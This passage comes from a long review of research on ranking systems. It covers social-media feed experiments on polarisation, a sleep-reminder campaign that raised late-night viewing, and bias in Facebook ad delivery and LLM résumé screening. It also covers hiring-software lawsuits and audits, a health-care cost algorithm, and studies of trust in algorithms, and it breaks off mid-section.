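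The new feeds lowered an index of users' experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Bad news can be upsetting, and both rankers inserted posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow. Add News reduced polarisation the most, but it also worsened users' experience the most. It was originally meant to improve their knowledge of the news, and it didn't.

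Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three, but none on wellbeing, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. If ten outcomes are independent, chance alone produces at least one result below the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. The effect on polarisation met that threshold but not a stricter one. The effect is more believable because the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar.

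Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, allows the same kind of experiment without an extension. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week test in which 2,000 US partisans used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

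Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that people shown the engagement-based feed overestimated how much the parties disliked each other. A feed can thus mislead people about the public without changing their own political opinions, and a survey of those opinions would miss the error.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

Those rankers followed fixed instructions, but a commercial recommender learns from whatever its users do, including how they respond to a safety measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which this learning seems to have reversed the intended effect of a health campaign.

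In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. and only until the user had received one. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from the control group.

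About 18.5% of the first group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The rise in late-night use faded slowly and was still 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected if the clips caused the rise.

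These averages include the four in five users who never received a clip. If assignment to the campaign affected users only through the clips, the people who received one because of it used the app 93% more at night than they otherwise would have. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video among the roughly 400 that the platform serves a user each day, and it should be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

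Luo and colleagues think the clips gave the recommender new data about users' tastes. A system that rarely shows a user celebrity videos collects little evidence of whether the user likes them. The campaign forced one into the feed, some people watched, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos and related material. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos had a 3.9% larger share of the treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and anime had a 2.5% larger share. Reading, cars and news had smaller shares. In general, categories gained more if fans of celebrity videos had already been watching them.

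The evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day, so people who stay up later for any reason may receive a different mix. Still, a message would be unlikely to change viewers' recommendations for two months just because they found it persuasive or novel.

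The researchers measured time in the app, not sleep. They interpret the result partly as a success because the system got better at matching videos to tastes, but the campaign failed in its own aim. A company that checked only whether the reminders reached people at night would have found that they did and declared the campaign a success.

### How the effects compare

The political experiments look contradictory at first, since some found effects on hostility between the parties and others found none.

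| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Effect on hostility between parties | Another notable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | 3 months | None detected | Much less time on the platforms |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 7 weeks | None detected | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Less anger while scrolling |
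| Stray and colleagues: five rankers | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Slightly worse user experience |

The conflict is smaller than it seems. Guess and colleagues could detect changes down to about 0.03 standard deviations, and Stray and colleagues found a change of 0.027, so an effect of that size could have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020. The interventions also differ, because a chronological feed can contain many hostile posts, while the extensions targeted hostility or added something to counter it.

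The thermometer readings aren't quite comparable. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees also includes people's cooler feelings towards their own. Both teams compare their results with the growth of partisan hostility in the US, equating them to about three years and two and a half years of growth, respectively. These comparisons convey the size of the effects but make them sound more permanent than the evidence allows, because neither team has shown that the change would last after the old feed returned.

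Stray and colleagues cite a review that found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees from other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, most of them single sessions. A new ranking achieves less per person, but a company can apply it to all its users and keep it running.

### Volunteers and rare harms

All four political experiments relied on adults who agreed to take part, and the people who agree are unusual. The X experiment admitted only people who used the platform at least several times a month. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 qualified for the analysis and 3,739 answered the final survey. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way. Heavy users with political feeds probably react more than the average person. But the extension's effect is weakened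 because it doesn't change what people see on their phones, where they do most of their scrolling.

An experiment's duration matters most for harms that build up slowly. Six months may be long enough for users to adjust to a new ranking, as Stray and colleagues argue, but it is short compared with the decade that many adults have spent on these platforms. If an algorithm has most of its lasting effect in the first weeks of use, as the results from X suggest, experiments on experienced users start too late to measure that effect.

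Severe harms are harder to detect because they are rare. Suppose a feed causes one user in 10,000 to suffer a serious injury during the study, and a safer feed would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The control group of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had 2,729 people, so we would expect about 0.3 injuries in it. The same rate would mean 100,000 injuries on a platform with a billion users.

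Only companies can run experiments of that size. The Chinese platform had more than 400 million daily users, so the 10% of registered users in its campaign must have included tens of millions of people. But its logs contain viewing times, not hospital admissions or money lost to fraud, and linking the logs to such records would raise serious privacy problems. Ethics also limits what anyone can test. Researchers may add hostile political posts to the feeds of consenting adults for a week, but no ethics board should let them add self-harm videos to the feeds of teenagers. They could test removing such videos, but would still need a very large number of participants.

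### When everyone's feed changes

An experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The participants' friends still see the old feed, share the same angry posts and talk about the same stories in person. People who post for a living have no reason to behave differently, because the participants are a negligible part of their audience.

If a platform changed everyone's feed, the effects could grow or shrink. Politicians and journalists who now gain reach from attacks might moderate their tone. Stray and colleagues expect the effects of their rankers to grow for this reason, and they cite evidence that less polarised users go on to share less polarising posts. The effects could shrink because, once people who write posts know that a ranker rewards compassion and curiosity, some will learn to imitate the wording without the substance,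 just as others learned to write posts that provoke replies.

If one model serves both groups and keeps learning during the experiment, what it learns from the treated users may change what the control group sees. The difference between the groups would then shrink, and the experiment would understate the effect of the change being tested.

A company could capture more of these effects by assigning whole cities or countries to different rankings, so that most of a person's friends and favorite authors would have the same ranking. But it would then have only a few dozen units to compare, each with its own news and politics, so it could detect only large effects.

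## Tests of systems that rank people for jobs, housing, credit and care

Researchers can test a system that ranks people without the thousands of volunteers and weeks of scrolling that they need to study a feed. In a paired test, they submit the same person's details twice with only one attribute changed, such as the name on a résumé, and compare the two scores, ranks or decisions. With adverts, they compare the audiences that the platform chooses.

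Suppose researchers send an employer 1,000 pairs of applications. The two in each pair are identical except that one has a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The employer calls back both applicants in 300 pairs, neither in 600, only the one with the White name in 60 and only the one with the Black name in 40. The callback rates differ by only 2 percentage points, (60 − 40)/1,000, because 40 pairs in each direction cancel out. But the name may have mattered in all 100 pairs where the decisions differed, or one pair in ten.

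A paired test measures how a system responds to a cue, but a cue usually signals more than the trait being tested. A name, for example, also suggests education, income and citizenship. The test also can't detect bias that doesn't come from the system's response to the cue, and that kind of bias turned out to be crucial in health care.

### Why people rarely learn that a system excluded them

Someone who sees a scam advert can take a screenshot and complain, but people can't do that with a hospital's job advert they never see. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, contrast this with newspapers and television, where anyone can look at adverts aimed at other people. Facebook may infer that a user isn't interested in working at a lumber yard and withhold the advert without the user or the employer finding out, even if the employer wants to reach that user.

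Job applicants learn that an employer rejected them, but usually not why, or whether software was involved. If a recruiter interviews the top 30 applicants in a ranking, the employer will discover that some are unsuitable, but not that the applicant ranked 350th would have been excellent. Complaints and company records therefore provide much less evidence of wrongful exclusion than of harmful exposure.

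### Job and housing adverts on Facebook

Ali and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for eleven kinds of job. They ran all the adverts at the same time for 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Only the text, picture and linked job listings differed. The adverts faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition could not explain a difference in who saw them.

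Facebook reported the gender and location of the people who saw an advert, but not their race, so the researchers used location to infer each viewer's probable race. They used voter records from North Carolina, which list race, to build audiences of Black voters from some areas and White voters from others.

| Job advertised | Audience that Facebook chose |
|---|---|
| Lumberjack | More than 90% men, more than 70% White |
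| Janitor | More than 65% women, more than 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

Housing adverts varied too. White users made up about 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses.

To find out how Facebook made these choices, Ali and colleagues used pictures that were 98% transparent, so people saw a blank square but software could still read the image. The stereotypically masculine transparent pictures reached more men than the feminine ones did, as the visible versions had. Facebook was evidently classifying pictures automatically and using the result to choose an audience, without waiting to see who clicked.

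The advertiser's budget also affected who saw the adverts. Identical adverts reached an audience that was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one, which is consistent with women costing more to reach. A small employer could therefore exclude women without intending to. These figures come from the researchers' own adverts, and other lumberjack adverts might reach a different audience.

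### Separating bias from qualifications

US employment law allows preferences based on genuine job requirements, so a skewed audience isn't necessarily unlawful. Facebook could argue that more men than women are qualified lumberjacks. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) ruled out differences in qualifications by comparing two adverts for almost the same job. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers in North Carolina, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If the platform considered only qualifications, the two adverts should have reached similar audiences.

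The researchers did the same with software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and with sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. They ran each pair on three audiences. Facebook's audiences differed significantly in all nine comparisons, in the same direction as the companies' or industries' existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and barely so. Nine tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time.

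The LinkedIn result rules out a skew as large as Facebook's, but not a small one. In one LinkedIn run, among viewers whose gender the researchers could infer, women made up about 49% of the Domino's audience and 54% of the Instacart audience. Each audience had fewer than 500 such viewers, so a five-point gap could easily arise by chance.

Imana and colleagues had first asked both platforms to find people likely to act on the advert. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each kind of job. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains part of the skew, and Facebook's ranking must explain the rest.

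### Meta's remedy and its price

In 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System". While an advert runs, the system compares its audience with the people who could have seen it, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. For gender,

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

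If men and women each account for half of the eligible views and an advert's audience is 40% men, the variance is 10%. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of 10% or less by gender in 91.7% of adverts and by estimated race in 81%.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running each advert with and without the housing label that switches it on. They used adverts for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta may reject a housing advert without the label. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 unlabelled adverts and below 10% in all 18 labelled ones.

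Meta's system succeeds by its own measure, but across the 36 pairs, the labelled adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less than they did without the system. Achieving equality this way spreads wrongful exclusion more evenly but does not reduce it. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advert's budget between groups reached more people in every group, at lower cost, than Meta's system did.

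The settlement also measures an advert's audience in views rather than people, so an advert seen once by each of 100 men and 100 times by one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Every advert counts equally towards the target, whatever its size, so Meta could meet the target while leaving out the largest campaigns. Judging by the sizes of political adverts, the largest 19% could account for 79% of views. There is no evidence that Meta does this.

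Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where no legal target applies. The audience for the hair-product advert was about 43–44% Black with the housing label and 55–60% with an employment or credit label, which is not far below the 60–65% with no label. This suggests that the system corrects much less for jobs and credit, although the evidence comes from a single advert shown to three audiences.

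### European rulings on job adverts

The campaign group Global Witness ran real job adverts in Britain without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. Its tests in five other countries also showed similar biases, according to KVIA. Global Witness did not pair jobs that require similar qualifications, so the results could reflect stereotyping, differences in who is qualified, or both.

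The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights still found the evidence sufficient and ruled against Meta in February 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the institute held that the tests created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta had failed to rebut it. Such a presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data an outsider would need. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

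The Dutch body did not find the age discrimination the complainants had alleged, one of their lawyers said in an October 2026 interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about sex discrimination in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do, NDTV reports. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. Both bodies issue opinions and recommendations, which are not binding in the way a court judgment is.

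### Language models as recruiters

An employer can now ask a language model to read every application. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models with a design taken from a field experiment on human employers. They gave each model an entry-level vacancy and an invented applicant, and told it to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White.

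| Who decided | Released | Advantage for White-sounding names, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 108 large US companies (field experiment) | – | +1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favored Black-sounding names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. None favored White-sounding names. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

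Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations and suggest that companies' later training of their models caused it. That may be right, but the panel has only one model from 2023, so it can't show that other models of that time favored White applicants.

The average gap also understates how arbitrary some models are. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, although the net gap was only three percentage points. It favored the applicant with the Black-sounding name in most of these pairs, but favored the other applicant in many. Anyone rejected because of their name is wrongly excluded, whichever group the model favors on average.

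### Why the audits disagree

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave models more tasks and found an advantage for men in salary estimates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a recommendation, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in that of a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

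The versions differed in wording as well as names. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". When Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, so an audit that changes only names would miss a bias against the words women often use to describe themselves, or that others use to describe them.

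These results and Gao and colleagues' can both be true, since a model might invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less. Other studies that Keita and colleagues review had mixed results. One found higher scores for women but lower ones for Black men. In another, Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female applicants. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

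*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested a version of each résumé with no name. It reports that one Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower whenever the résumé had a name, whatever race the name suggested, while one Claude model scored well-qualified applicants higher when they were named. A test that compared only named applicants could find no racial gap in either case.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether a model rated applicants one at a time or ranked them against each other affected the results about as much as the names did.

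An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit, even of the same model, if its prompt, vacancies or scoring method differ from the audit's. These studies also prompted general-purpose models directly, and none tested a commercial hiring product in use. Most varied race and gender, but the best-known lawsuit over hiring software also concerns age and disability.

### Workday and Eightfold

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to large employers. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges discrimination on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges in his complaint that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

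The court's rulings so far have decided only whether Mobley's case may proceed, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could in principle be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. In June 2026 it refused to dismiss further claims, Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" before that ruling, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. A hearing on whether the case can become a class action is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

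A shared model that repeatedly made the same mistake about Mobley could explain his long run of rejections, but so could other causes. To determine the cause, his lawyers would need Workday's scores, the employers' settings and the records of other applicants. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for workers who say Meta used discriminatory AI tools to select them for layoffs.

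The suit against Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, avoids that difficulty by not alleging discrimination. The question in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether scoring applicants makes a company subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute the reports that credit agencies sell about them (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). If the law covers hiring scores, rejected applicants could find out what the software had concluded and correct mistakes. Mills described the question as still unsettled in October 2026.

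Mills also reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against "disparate impact" conflicts with Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A disparate impact claim is the natural way to challenge a model that was not instructed to discriminate, so a federal retreat would leave more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits.

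### What New York City's audits measure

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

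If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The audits cover sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

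The ratio can't show whether a tool wrongly excluded anyone, because it ignores qualifications. A tool that advanced 40% of men and 40% of women would have a perfect ratio of 1, even if it chose the best men and picked the women at random. A ratio of 0.75 could reflect a real difference in experience between the men and women who applied. Paired tests rule out that explanation, but the law doesn't require them.

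Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

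New York State's comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement in December 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years. Enforcement that relies on complaints will find little wrongdoing when people don't know that software ranked them.

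The EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as "high-risk", which brings duties to assess and monitor them. But an amendment postponed those duties until December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of misranking comes from American health care, where many hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such system's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

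The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

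To estimate how many patients were wrongly excluded, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A paired test would not have found this error, because the software did not use race, and changing a patient's recorded race from Black to White would not have changed the score. The error came from the choice of what to predict, and the researchers could find it only because they had an independent measure of need. A model that passes every name-swap test could be wrong in the same way if, for example, it learned to predict which applicants past managers had promoted.

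Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the software's manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the model predicted a combination of cost and health instead, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that, from May 2025, requires hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. The rule doesn't prescribe a test, so an organisation that only checks whether a tool uses race could still fail to notice that the tool was designed to predict the wrong thing.

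Gao and colleagues cite a study of mortgage data by Fuster and colleagues (2022), which found that machine learning predicted defaults better than older methods but increased disparities between racial groups, because the groups did not benefit equally from the better predictions.

### Are human recruiters less biased?

Companies that sell these systems can argue that human decision-makers are biased too, and there is strong evidence for this. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring that had changed little over time. Another review found that discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive applicants was at least as severe.

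Gao and colleagues offer the most direct comparison because they copied the design of an experiment on real employers. They found that employers favored White applicants by 1.6 percentage points, while the newer models favored neither group or favored Black applicants. A Black applicant would on average do better with most of those models than with those employers. But the relative effect of a gap in percentage points depends on how many applicants are accepted. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names, because employers called back so few applicants. If a model accepted 60% of applicants, the same gap would mean only about 5% more acceptances. The real employers also received applications that looked genuine, whereas a model tested with a bare prompt may behave differently in a company's own software.

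Human and automated bias may also follow different patterns. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an experiment that sent four résumés to each job advert, found no evidence that employers' discrimination depended on which groups already dominated an occupation. Facebook's advert delivery, by contrast, tended to reproduce the existing make-up of the workforce. An employer that replaced human judgement with software could therefore help some applicants and exclude others.

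Ranking systems don't always replace human judgment. A recruiter may follow a biased ranking or correct it. In the health-care case, doctors could decide whom to enrol after seeing the scores, but they corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than a better prediction target would have.

Researchers can test software far more thoroughly than they can test any recruiter. Keita and colleagues planned almost 1.5 million requests, more than any employer would answer if they were job applications. A company can also correct a model once and apply the correction everywhere, while retraining thousands of recruiters is slow and uncertain. But an uncorrected model can repeat its bias for every employer that uses it, and outsiders usually can't run these tests on the commercial products that screen real applicants.

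## Experiments and surveys on trust

Whether a recruiter corrects a biased ranking depends on how much they rely on the software, and people can rely on software they don't trust. Trust is the belief that a system will serve its user well, while reliance is acting on its output. Someone who complains that a video app is mostly rubbish but still watches it for three hours every evening relies on the app without trusting it.

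A person is justified in relying on a system if they can expect to do better with it than with any available alternative, after accounting for the harm from its errors. For an evening viewer, the alternatives include a chronological feed, a film and going to bed. The system doesn't have to be very accurate. A person can reasonably rely on a forecast that is wrong 40% of the time if their own guesses are wrong 60% of the time.

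Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a platform's logs. To learn whether the reliance is justified, they also need to know how the system compares with the alternatives. Many experiments therefore use forecasts, which researchers can check against what happened.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with more than 2,300 participants. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same information.

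Four of the experiments randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither in a practice round, always with the correct answers. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their cash bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger.

The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for airline passengers. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the largest experiment, which used the airline task, gives the number who chose the model:

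| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's chose the model less often than people who knew nothing about its performance, even though the great majority saw it do better. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently reduced confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger mistakes usually didn't reduce confidence in the person. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the person.

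Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The instructions described the model as sophisticated, so participants may have expected it to be almost perfect. Its advantage in the student task was also hard to notice. The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants' earned $1.38. At those rates, about 2.7 of the model's 15 practice forecasts would have been close enough to earn money, compared with 2.1 of a participant's. But in the airline task, participants' forecasts were off by about eight places on average and the model's by about four, a difference that should have been easier to see over ten practice forecasts.

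### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's estimates. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, hears an estimate of 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%, because they moved halfway toward it.

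| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict whether someone would find a stranger attractive | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to human advice.

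In the airline task from the earlier research, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over their own judgment. In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source and forecast less accurately than members of the public who received the algorithm's advice. But that comparison used only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, so it is weak evidence that experts generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms.

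People can also prefer an algorithm and still rely on it too little. Participants gave a weight of only 34% to advice that combined the estimates of 314 people, when they would have done best to adopt it almost completely.

### Explaining the conflicting results

The results of the two sets of experiments were mostly consistent for people who hadn't seen an algorithm make a mistake. In the airline experiment, more than half of those people chose the model. Logg and colleagues studied advice before participants received any feedback, while the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found came from watching the algorithm err. Overconfidence explains some of the remaining difference, because people find an algorithm less attractive when the alternative is their own judgment.

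Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposal, that people accept algorithms for decisions about others but not about themselves. This doesn't fit the student forecasts well, since those also concerned other people.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is the broadest attempt to reconcile the findings, pooling 163 studies. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that these cover more than 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision. The pooled results suggest that people prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision needs to account for individual circumstances. For example, they tend to favor AI for detecting fraud, but not for job interviews or therapy.

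The rule helps explain why the same person might welcome automated removal of scam adverts but object to automated screening of job applications. It is harder to apply to feeds, because companies build them around each user's behavior, yet MIT quotes Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, as saying that people often view AI as "impersonal". The analysis concerns perceived capability, so people may prefer an AI that is less capable than they think.

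Other results suggest that a general dislike of algorithms is weaker than early research implied. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for human answers. *In Praise of Computation* found that people making simple choices in a variety of settings were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm.

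### The pull of the top position

Users of a feed pick items to open from a list, and few ever compare the feed's choices with those a person would make. The top item may get the most clicks because it is the best, because people trust the ranking, or because they start reading at the top. Researchers have to change the order of the items to separate the effect of position from that of quality.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reviews search engine experiments in which a result's position influenced how relevant and credible people considered it, independently of its content. Whoever controls the order can therefore affect people's judgments without changing the results themselves. Researchers call this the search engine manipulation effect.

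Chan and colleagues tested whether the same happens on Reddit, a discussion site. They captured screens of ten posts from its feed of popular posts and rotated the order, so a post at the top for one participant was in the middle or at the bottom for others. Rotation kept nearly all of each post's neighbors the same. The 585 participants, all Americans who had used Reddit, each saw three screens and picked one to three posts per screen that they would like to read.

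Participants picked the top post 36% of the time and the tenth post 24% of the time. After adjustment for differences between posts, the odds of selection were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the list than at the top. But only 4.6% of participants said position had influenced them, while 94% mentioned content. Position had no significant effect on how participants rated posts for relevance, quality or seeming misleading.

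Position therefore affected what people chose but had no detectable effect on their trust. A simple explanation is that people read downwards and stop once they have found enough interesting posts. The experiment probably understates the effect of position on choice in a real feed, where many users never scroll as far as the tenth post. The exact percentages may not apply to ordinary use, because participants saw still images and had to choose something.

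This also makes clicks harder to interpret. A ranking model trained on clicks without a correction for position can overrate the first post, which gets extra clicks for being first, and keep it there. Chan and colleagues suggest shuffling the top few posts, which would spread attention more evenly and give the company a better measure of what people like. Users would be slightly worse off whenever the original order was better.

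### Recruiters who follow biased advice

Employers often keep a person in the hiring process to catch mistakes made by hiring software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether this works when the software is racially biased. They analyzed 1,526 hiring decisions that 528 Americans made in 16 occupations.

For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the fifth applicant therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

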